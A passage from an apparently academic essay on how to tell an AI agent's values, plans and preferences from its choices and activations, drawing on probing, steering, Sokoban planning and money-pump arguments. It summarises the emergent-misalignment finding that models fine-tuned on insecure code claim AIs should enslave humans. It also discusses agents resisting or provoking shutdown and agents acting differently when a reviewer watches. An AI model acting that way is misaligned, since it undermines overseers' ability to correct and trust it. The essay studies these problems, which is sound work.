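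The 1999 result assumes that the agent pursues its reward perfectly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat a policy as the output of a planner, which is any procedure that turns a reward into actions. An agent that always archives the user's thesis may value the thesis and plan well. It may instead want the thesis destroyed and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Or it may value nothing and have a planner that archives files regardless of the reward. The three agents act identically in every possible situation, so further observation cannot tell them apart.

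Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not identify its values, because absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, it takes only two minus signs to turn a good planner with one reward into a perverse planner with the opposite reward. The explanation we would accept for a human being, with real values and a long list of particular weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated than either. They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observed behaviour alone does not supply.

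The studies of language models all make such assumptions. Thurstone's model treats variation in an agent's answers as noise around a stable utility. Mazeika and colleagues read a preference for the letter "A" as indifference, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a bias and subtract it. A dip on a ladder could be a mistake by an agent that values every improvement, or an accurate report from one that does not. These assumptions are often reasonable, and we make similar ones about each other. But with people we can draw on what we know of human weaknesses, and nobody has comparable knowledge of how a trained network goes wrong.

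### Plans and preferences in the choice data

Forced choice is particularly bad at distinguishing plans from preferences. Suppose an agent avoids the most invasive option on its menu. An experimenter who asked only about pairs would find that a preference ranking fits the agent's choices extremely well, and would wrongly conclude that it ranks outcomes.

When an agent must choose and splits evenly between two options, the experimenter also cannot tell whether it permits both, is indifferent between them or has no view. She could let the agent answer that either option is acceptable, or that it cannot compare them. She could then improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent should choose the improved option every time, while an agent whose plan merely permits both may still choose either.

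The most useful tool for detecting a rule is a ladder, a series of versions of the same choice in which the stakes rise step by step. Suppose an agent can leave the user's files alone or delete them to free space, and seven versions of the choice raise the amount of space from one gigabyte to a million. If the agent weighs the space against the loss of the files, its rate of deletion should rise and at some point pass 50%. If it has a rule against unauthorised deletion, the rate should stay at zero. The rate should also stay at zero if the agent has stopped paying attention to the question, so the experimenter needs to vary the user's permission as well. Once the user agrees, an agent with the rule should become willing to delete the files even for a single gigabyte, while an inattentive agent should not change.

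Ladders cannot rule out an enormous penalty for unauthorised deletion, but an agent with such a penalty might reach its answer differently from an agent with the plan. The first has to weigh the penalty against the space that deletion would free, whereas the second can refuse as soon as it recognises that the user has not agreed. A record of choices does not show how the agent reached its answer.

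## Reading an agent's values from its internal states

To find out how the disk-cleaning agent reached its answer, an engineer can measure its activations while it decides. Even a small language model produces about two thousand unlabeled numbers per layer for each piece of text. Researchers therefore use probes to look for information in the activations and steering to test what they do.

### Probes and steering

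A probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose the engineer records the activations in 500 cases where the user wants a file and 500 where she does not. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results with a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

Training adjusts the weights until wanted files get positive scores and unwanted files get negative ones. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The further a file's activations lie along this direction, the more confidently the probe classifies the file as wanted.

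To steer the network, the engineer changes its activations along such a direction while it runs. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, she can add some of it or take it out altogether:

h′ = h + αv (adding), h′ = h − (h·v)v (removing).

Here α sets the strength of the change, and h·v measures how far the activations extend along v. If the agent starts deleting wanted files after she removes the direction, the direction probably helped keep it from deleting them before.

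Probing is one of several ways to find a direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of method. Some compare activations on chosen inputs, some search for a change that makes the outputs score higher on the concept, and some use an algorithm to discover features that people interpret afterwards. A direction found from inputs may have no effect on what the network does. Optimising outputs may produce a direction that changes behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

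### When a pattern of activations represents something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Finding information about ownership in an agent's activations is only weak evidence that the agent has a view about ownership. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could therefore work out who owns a file from activations that only preserve the file's path. The probe would then be inferring ownership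 itself, and the agent might have no view about it. Experimenters guard against this by keeping probes simple and by training a second probe on the raw input for comparison.

The misrepresentation condition also requires a looser notion of information than Fred Dretske's. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that, on Dretske's notion, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state that did nothing but carry information could never be mistaken. There is no agreed list of wrongful acts to check a state against, but the engineer can produce a mistake without settling any ethical question, by putting the user's name on one of the agent's own temporary files. If the state that normally precedes a refusal then becomes active and the agent doesn't delete the file, the state has misfired because of a false belief about ownership.

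*Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include misrepresentation among its conditions for representation. It also objects that Harding's definition of representation is relative to a particular task, which makes claims about what a network represents less general. I think defining representation by task is an advantage when studying learned values. A state may help a model answer exam questions about ethics but play no part when the same model runs commands on a disk, so whether the state represents wrongness can depend on the task.

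Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for a state that functions as a belief, all of which come in degrees:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
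- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

They think misrepresentation needs no separate mention, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. They want several requirements because probes that meet only one have failed. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to detect whether a model took statements to be true, and the probes were accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%.

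A probe's accuracy is poor evidence of which concept it tracks, because experimenters can only test it on settled questions. On those questions, "true" coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners", so the probe could be tracking either. The problem is worse for "wrong", because the test cases have to be acts that nearly everyone condemns, and such cases can't distinguish "wrong" from "condemned by nearly everyone". Testing for coherence helps a little, since a state that represents prohibition should respond in opposite ways to "deleting this is forbidden" and "deleting this is permitted". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal apply a check of this kind to probes that separate harmful statements from safe ones in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*.

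The requirement that a model use the representation is the most important and the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. But they note that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Likewise, the effect of changing an agent's representation of wrongful deletion depends on the agent's aims, since it may recognise wrongful deletions only in order to predict complaints.

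### Six moral directions

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues hold that human moral judgement rests on a few foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained a separate linear probe for each foundation. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the study repeated the analysis on two larger models from the same family. All three had been pretrained but not trained on human feedback.

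Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training the probe and 8 for testing it. Each pair matched a sentence about, say, betrayal with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Every probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer. But each probe was tested on only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%.

The six directions are mostly distinct but have something in common. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the network had a single detector for moral content, the cosines would be close to 1, and if it kept the foundations entirely separate, they would be close to 0.

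A shared component could be a by-product of the method, because the probes all contrast loaded sentences with neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with six non-moral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment, and the average cosine between their probes was only 0.013. When the six probes shared one pool of neutral sentences, the average rose to 0.53. The method can therefore create a shared component, but only when the probes share neutral sentences, and each moral probe had its own.

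The directions may still share emotional charge rather than anything moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are upsetting, and the study had no comparison set of upsetting sentences without moral content. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues similarly ask whether steering a model with emotion directions changes its political answers about as much as steering it with directions for duty-based and outcome-based moral reasoning.

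The six categories also partly reflect the experimenter's choice of labels. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations of the 7-billion-parameter model by similarity, without using the labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). The directions also did not fall into the two families that the psychological theory predicts, one protecting individuals and the other binding groups together. This last result is weak, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the test could not have reached the usual standard of significance whatever the data.

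The study also covers dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. About 12% of a typical dilemma's direction lay within the plane of its two foundations, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. The evidence is too weak to support Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model represents moral tension itself, not a judgement it has already reached. Much of the other 88% may reflect style, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, since the dilemmas were little stories and the other sentences were plain statements. The probes were also trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would not have detected a verdict if the model had one.

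Over the first 36,000 steps of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining, the average cosine rose from 0.06 to a peak of 0.34 at about step 5,000, then drifted down to 0.29. The probes' accuracy rose from chance to about 97% by the time of the peak. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson warns that accuracy levels off too early to show what changes during the rest of training. Even so, a network can evidently distinguish moral from neutral sentences, and one kind of moral sentence from another, before it has received any reward. Finding these distinctions in a finished agent is therefore not evidence that training gave the agent values.

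Nearly all of this concerns detection. The study's only tests of whether the model uses these directions were preliminary ones on the larger dense model, with 48 prompts. Removing a foundation's direction disturbed the model's continuations for that foundation more than for the others, and adding the direction had the opposite effect. But the study didn't compare these directions with random ones, and the largest effects came from changes far outside the network's normal range. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, give more attention to use. Their study covers 14 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and they report that steering along moral directions predictably shifts behaviour relevant to the matching foundation. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) also checks the effects of steering on both hidden states and generated text. These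 results make it likely that moral directions influence what models say about morality, but they don't establish whether the directions influence what an agent does with a user's files.

### Learning from value without storing it

If an agent's standard is a ranking, we might expect to find an internal state that represents the value of each option. Some training methods, such as Q-learning, build in such a state. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use for language models, adjust the policy directly. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that these methods still need value. The argument is conceptual and is aimed at neuroscientists who hoped to explain animal behaviour without assuming that brains compute values.

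In the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, the agent tries a course of action, and the method then changes the network's weights θ in proportion to

Σ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action taken at step t more probable. Rₜ is the total discounted reward that followed that step, which is an estimate of the action's value. Actions that led to more reward therefore get a larger increase in probability.

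The immediate reward could not replace Rₜ in setting the size of the boost. In the version of the disk example with a penalty for deletion, deleting the files earns 6 points at once, while compressing them earns nothing at once but 9 in total after discounting. If Rₜ sets the size of the boost, compressing gets 9 and deleting gets 6, and over many attempts the agent comes to favour archiving. If the immediate reward set it, compressing would get no boost and the agent would learn to delete.

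Fox and Loewenstein conclude that a policy-gradient agent needs value for learning but not for acting. They call its representation of value "volatile" because the method computes the number, Rₜ, uses it once and does not store it for the policy to use. They still say that the agent represents value, because they count the whole learning algorithm as part of the agent. That is reasonable for an animal, which never stops learning, but less helpful for a language model whose weights no longer change, because the process that computed Rₜ ended with training.

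A network might come to represent value because doing so helps it choose. Probes have recovered utilities from language models' activations, which is consistent with this, but the experiments did not test whether the models use those utilities to choose. A network might also store less than a value, such as only which action is better. As Fox and Loewenstein mention, this is often much easier to find out than how much better it is. And the standard notion of value assumes steady discounting and indifference to risk, so an agent that had learned to keep risks below a limit would not have a standard value for a probe to find.

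### A narrow lesson with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, bears on whether networks have one general concept of good and bad. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it said that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. The original model gave almost no such answers. In a control experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote the same code, but the users had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. So the model in the main experiment seems to have generalized from something about the assistant's apparent intentions,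 not from the flaws themselves.

Later work found a shared direction behind the change. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, which made it misaligned in other areas too (with this kind of training data, the rate of misaligned answers could reach 40%). They took the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Removing that direction from other misaligned versions of the model, some of them trained on different bad advice, made misaligned answers much rarer. This meets a demanding version of the use condition, because a direction from one model controlled the behavior of models that had learned from different examples.

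One explanation is that the network has a general concept of badness, which connects careless code, harmful medicine and contempt for human beings, and that fine-tuning made the network favour what it represents as bad. The concept would keep its content, but its influence on action would reverse. Externalists about moral motivation should expect such a change to be possible. This explanation also fits the finding by Liga and colleagues that verdicts about morality, prudence, manners and taste rely on much the same attention heads.

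Another explanation is that the direction represents a type of speaker. Researchers at OpenAI found a feature of GPT-4o that strongly affected emergent misalignment. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it a toxic persona. Leibo and colleagues' theory that an agent does what a person like itself would do predicts this kind of change. On this theory, the fine-tuned model has learned what sort of assistant it is and acts like that assistant in other situations too.

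The two explanations predict different judgements of others' conduct. If fine-tuning reversed the model's evaluations, it should approve of another assistant's insecure code or harmful advice. If fine-tuning only gave the model a bad character to play, it could still classify such conduct correctly, as a novelist can write a murderer without approving of murder. To test this, an experimenter would have to get the model to answer out of character, which may be difficult. I find the persona explanation somewhat more likely, because the control experiment changed only the reason for writing the code. But a network can hardly represent a bad character without representing some of what makes the character bad, so even this explanation requires a fairly general evaluative distinction, though the distinction need not guide the model when it plays a good character.

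### Plans that experimenters have read and altered

The best evidence of plans inside a network comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

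Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe saw only the 32 activations that correspond to its square, yet it did far better than a probe that saw the square itself. When they drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate as the agent continued computing. In some examples, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and replace it with a longer one. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

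To test whether the agent used the information the probe detected, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the agent's representation of the squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel at the start of the long route. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent then took the long route, with the result for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

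| Route altered | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| The path of a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The effects of the random directions varied widely, but the trained ones did better at every layer. The agent's decoded plan also changed to match the new route. These states satisfy all three of Harding's conditions, because they carry information about future moves, the agent uses them, and they can be wrong, for example when a plan lacks an arrow it needs.

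Language models also prepare for later steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found that the model chose a rhyme before it began the second line, then wrote the line to end with that word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

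These are plans in the ordinary sense, like a plan to catch the early train. The Sokoban probes do not distinguish options the agent rules out from options it merely does not take, a distinction that a normative plan in Gibbard's sense would make. The label "never" applies to a square irrelevant to the puzzle, a route that would have worked equally well, and a push that would permanently trap a box in a corner. The agent may have another state that distinguishes the push that traps the box from the harmless alternative, and levels with two equally short routes would be a good place to look for it. The two rhymes are closer to a normative plan, since the model represented more than one acceptable ending, but their activity might reflect only how likely each word was.

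A normative plan also covers other agents, but these experiments don't test whether the Sokoban agent would treat another player's fatal push differently from a harmless detour. It may well have no internal state that represents this difference, because it never had to assess anyone else's play.

### Telling a ranking from a stored plan

The following experiment is an original proposal with no reported results. It combines the steering method of Bush and colleagues with the differences between rankings and plans. Suppose an engineer has found a direction that separates the options the disk-cleaning agent refuses from those it accepts, with deletion at the refused end. She moves deletion's activations towards the accepted end in small steps, leaving the other options' activations unchanged, and records what the agent chooses from four menus.

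If the state is a ranking, deletion's position on the direction is its score. With the utilities used earlier (archiving 1, leaving the files 0.7, deleting 0), the push should change the agent's choice from a menu only once it raises deletion's score above that of the best alternative. If the state is a stored plan, it marks deletion as ruled out, and the agent chooses by preference among the remaining options. If the agent prefers to free as much space as possible, and deletion frees the most, it should delete wherever it can as soon as the push removes the mark. If the state only detects what people condemn, the push should not affect the agent's choices, though it may affect what the agent says about deletion.

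| Menu | Ranking | Stored plan | Mere detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, archive | No change | No change | No change |
| Leave, delete | Deletes after a push of 0.7 | Deletes once the mark disappears | No change |
| Archive, delete | Deletes after a push of 1 | Deletes at the same point | No change |
| Leave, archive, delete | Deletes after a push of 1 | Deletes at the same point | No change |

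The engineer does not need to know the units, only whether the agent's choices change on one menu after another, in order of how good the best alternative on each one is, or on all the menus at once. The menu without deletion is a control. If the agent's choice between leaving and archiving changes too, the push has disrupted something more general. She should also repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length, and keep the pushes within the range that the network's activations normally cover.

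A ranking with an enormous penalty for deletion could look like a plan here, because the alternatives would differ so little compared with the penalty that all the menus would seem to change together. The engineer can check for this by varying how much space deletion frees. Suppose the penalty equals the benefit of freeing 1,000 gigabytes, and the benefit is proportional to the space freed. A push that cancels half the penalty should then make the agent willing to delete for anything over 500 gigabytes. Under a stored plan, the agent should refuse any amount while the mark is in place, and accept a single gigabyte once it is gone. Networks are noisy, so a partial push might remove the mark on half the trials. The agent would then delete about half the time, at much the same rate for one gigabyte as for a thousand.

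Some plans depend on which options are available, such as the rule against taking the most invasive one. To test for such a plan, the engineer can copy an internal state from one decision into another. She records the agent's state for archiving the files when the only alternative is leaving them, so that archiving is the most invasive option. She then inserts that state into a decision where deletion is also available and the agent would normally archive. An agent with a fixed ranking has the same state for archiving in both cases, so the insertion should change nothing. An agent with the rule should now treat archiving as ruled out and leave the files instead, provided it still treats deletion as ruled out too.

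If the push doesn't change the agent's choices, the result is harder to interpret. Networks often have several ways to produce the same behavior, so the agent may keep refusing because another state compensates for the one the engineer altered. She would need to try several layers and several ways of finding the direction before concluding that she had found a mere detector. She also has to rule out an agent that consults a detector only to predict complaints. The push will make such an agent delete when a reviewer reads the log, but when it expects no complaints, it should delete even without the push. She therefore has to present each menu both with and without a reviewer, and the agent has to believe that the reviewer is present in one case and absent in the other.

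Even clear evidence of a stored plan wouldn't show whether the plan is normative. The engineer could learn more by repeating the push while the agent reads a transcript in which another agent deletes a user's files. If the push changes the agent's own choices but the agent still objects to the other agent's deletion, the state guides its decisions, and its view about deletion is represented elsewhere.

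## Coherence requirements and the arguments for them

An agent that deletes a user's files but objects when another agent does the same has attitudes that do not fit together. Philosophers and economists have proposed many rules about how attitudes should fit, which they call coherence requirements. Such a rule only excludes certain combinations of attitudes, such as planning to archive the files tonight and also planning to switch the archive off this afternoon. It does not settle which files the agent should protect. Some of these rules concern preferences, others plans or normative judgements, and an argument for one kind often does not support another.

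### Preferences, plans and judgements

The requirements on preferences are mostly the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, especially completeness, transitivity and independence. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent prefers archiving the files to leaving them, leaving them to deleting them, and deleting them to archiving them. This cycle violates transitivity. The agent's plans and judgements may still be coherent. For example, it may judge all three actions permitted, decide to archive the files tonight, schedule the compression first and carry out the plan.

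The best-known requirements on plans come from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Plans should be consistent, so that the agent could carry them all out together if its beliefs were true. They should be means–end coherent, so an agent that intends to archive the files, and believes it must compress them first, should come to intend to compress them. They should also be fairly stable, so that the agent doesn't reopen them without good reason. Bratman explained these norms by what plans do for people, who have little time to think and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. If an agent plans to archive a user's files at midnight, she can arrange a backup for one o'clock, but only if the agent doesn't reconsider every few minutes.

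An agent can violate these norms while its preferences satisfy every axiom. It may rank archiving first, judge that it ought to archive, and intend to do so at midnight, yet reach midnight without ever intending to compress anything.

The simplest requirement on normative judgements is that an agent not judge the same act both required and forbidden. For example, an agent might conclude that archiving is required because the user requested it, and that archiving is forbidden because a company rule prohibits moving data off the disk. If it never compares the two conclusions, it may hold both while ranking archiving first and having a workable plan to do it. Since an act is required only if omitting it is not permitted, the two judgements together imply that the agent has no permitted option.

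The last example assumes that judgements are separate states from plans and preferences, as they are for Wedgwood. An expressivist would describe it differently. For Gibbard, an agent that judges archiving both required and forbidden has ruled out everything it could do, so it has violated a requirement on plans. For Silk, the agent's preferences are incoherent, and decision theorists usually explain what is wrong with such preferences by the losses they cause the agent.

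### A money pump for cyclic preferences

Suppose the agent has a budget of computing credits, and another program controls the schedule and charges 1 credit for each change. Archiving is scheduled for tonight. The agent has the cyclic preferences described above and values each improvement more than a credit.

| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archiving | Deleting | 1 |
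| 2 | Deleting | Leaving | 2 |
| 3 | Leaving | Archiving | 3 |

The agent accepts every offer, because each gives it something it prefers. It then has the entry it started with and 3 credits fewer. After 100 rounds it will have paid 300 credits for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a dean who sells a new professor three contracts in turn at $20 a trade, until the professor is back at the first contract and $60 poorer.

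An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this by backward induction, predicting its later choices and working back from them. It predicts that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would lead it back to archiving, whereas refusing would leave it with deleting, which it prefers. It therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second, paying 1 credit for an option it prefers to the one it started with.

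Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a pump that works on agents of this kind. In the disk example, the program makes up to three offers and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay 1 credit and keep archiving.
2. Switch from archiving to leaving, free of charge.
3. Switch from archiving to deleting, free of charge.

The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers deleting to archiving. If it refused the second offer, it would therefore end up deleting, so it would accept the second and get leaving, which it prefers. If it refused the first offer, it would therefore end up with leaving, and it prefers archiving to leaving even at a cost of 1 credit. So it pays the credit at the first offer, although it could have kept archiving for free by refusing every offer. Older money pumps against agents with foresight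 relied on the assumption that an agent would still trust its own rationality after choosing irrationally. This pump does not need that assumption, because the choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence.

A defender of the cycle might count archiving after wasting a credit as a different outcome from archiving after wasting nothing. As with consequentialising, such distinctions need a limit, and Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home because staying would then be cowardly. His preferences need not form a cycle, because he may reasonably care about cowardice, and so staying at home can count as a different outcome when the alternative is mountaineering.

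The agent that avoids the most invasive option on its menu could use the same defense, if it is also reasonable to care about invasiveness. The limit is sensible, but it makes the argument against cycles less purely formal than it looks, because nobody can tell whether preferences are cyclic without first judging which differences matter.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

The argument for completeness requires a different money pump, because an agent that cannot compare two options has no preference cycle to exploit. Suppose A is archiving the files with a careful index, A-minus is archiving them without one, and B is leaving them where they are. The agent prefers A to A-minus but, like the earlier agent with incomparable values, does not rank B against either.

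The agent starts with A. The program offers B for A, and the agent may accept because it does not prefer A to B. The program then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again because it does not prefer B to A-minus. It now has A-minus, although it could have kept A by doing nothing. Neither trade went against its preferences, but together they make up a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

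John Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless. His example was an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell retract that view and say that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

This money pump is weaker than the one for cyclic preferences, though. An agent with cyclic preferences must accept every trade or choose something it likes less. An agent with incomplete preferences can refuse the second trade and keep B, which is no worse than A by its own standards. A program designed to profit from the agent might then only have exchanged one entry for another.

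### What the theorems say

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. They conclude that if capable agents avoid such strategies, they will maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited theorems and argued that none of them shows that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

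Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying their axioms have a utility function. Their theorem does not involve trades, losses or dominated strategies. Neither does Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking coherent preferences with avoiding domination, since it shows that a policy escapes domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it does not apply to an agent with a preference gap between archiving and leaving.

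Critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since every theorem has conditions and a summary in English cannot list them all. They also offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible switch between two outcomes, and it never loses money overall on a sequence of switches that ends where it began. Then its preferences cannot form a cycle, because it would pay for each switch around the cycle. Thornley accepts the proof. But the theorem rules out only cycles, and it assumes a kind of completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch.

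The two sides therefore agree about the mathematics and disagree mainly about how to describe it. Thornley is right that these results assume completeness and do not prove it, which is the point that matters for trained agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still uses the older description, presenting von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as a "coherence theorem" that helps explain why anyone should expect agents to maximise expected utility. It adds that competition may select for such agents, which is an empirical claim and would need its own evidence.

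### Not choosing worse than what one turned down

Thornley also describes how an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps with a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up indexed archiving for leaving the files where they are will then refuse plain archiving, which it likes less than indexed archiving, so the pump fails.

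Thornley argues that a policy like this never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent turns down X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. It would have done so only if at least one of them was no worse than X. Now suppose Y is worse than X, so the policy rules Y out and the agent must take Z. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X by transitivity. Both options would then be worse than X, and the agent would not have turned X down. So Z is not worse than Y, and taking it doesn't go against the agent's preferences. If the agent didn't know which offers were coming, a loss might reflect its ignorance instead of a fault in its preferences.

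In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen turns the idea into a general rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still open and acceptable to it, and follows any that was not beaten by another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that, under several assumptions about how agents look ahead, an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss, which is a stronger property than being impossible to force into one. The proofs do not require full transitivity, only that no chain of preferences and indifferences that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point.

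Thornley's interest in such agents is practical. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop people pressing its off switch if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it, and will try to get the switch pressed if it prefers what happens when somebody does. The assumptions include transitivity, backward induction and that the agent doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the switch. Thornley therefore proposes building agents that have no preference either way, which relies on gaps. If gaps led to dominated strategies, capable agents might be under pressure to close them.

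The protective policy might still close the gaps in the agent's preferences. Having given up A for B, the agent now refuses A-minus, just as it would if it preferred B to A-minus. After enough choices, it might act as though it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies that an agent that knows what choices are coming picks a whole plan at the outset, when several plans are acceptable. A mule that cannot compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. For agents that do not know what choices are coming, Petersen proves that some gaps remain however many choices they make.

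One critic answered that this only moves the problem to the start, since the agent's first choice commits it to one of the possible rankings. An engineer could still see the difference by running many copies of the agent from the same starting point. Some copies may archive and others leave if the gap is real, but all of them will leave if the agent prefers leaving.

### The cost of depending on the past

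Gustafsson's main objection to policies of this kind is that they make the rationality of a choice depend on the agent's past, whereas he holds that it depends only on what the agent can still reach. Imagine two agents with the same preferences, each choosing between leaving the files and archiving them without an index. One has just turned down indexed archiving, and the other never had that option. Under Thornley's policy, the first must leave the files and the second may do either. But the first agent can no longer choose indexed archiving, so it is hard to see why that option should affect its choice now. Gustafsson considers a close relative of Thornley's policy, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and concedes that it would block his argument for completeness. He rejects it because he sees nothing irrational in deviating when the agent doesn't prefer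 the plan.

If only the options ahead matter, a money pump can force a loss on an agent with incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's version has four offers. Suppose the agent starts with indexed archiving, and that it still can't compare archiving with leaving when either costs a credit or two.

| Offer | What the agent ends up with if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Indexed archiving, minus 1 credit |
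| 2 | Indexed archiving, minus 2 credits |
| 3 | Leaving the files, free of charge |
| 4 | Leaving the files, minus 1 credit |

At the fourth offer, the agent might keep indexed archiving or pay to leave the files, since it cannot compare the two. If it refuses the third offer, it therefore risks paying later to leave the files, which it could now do for free, and it cannot get anything it prefers to leaving them. A cautious agent would accept the third offer if it got that far. At the second offer, then, it could end up either paying 2 credits for archiving or leaving the files. If it refuses the first offer, it risks paying 2 credits instead of 1, again with no prospect of anything it prefers. So the cautious agent pays 1 credit immediately, though it could have kept indexed archiving for free by refusing all four offers.

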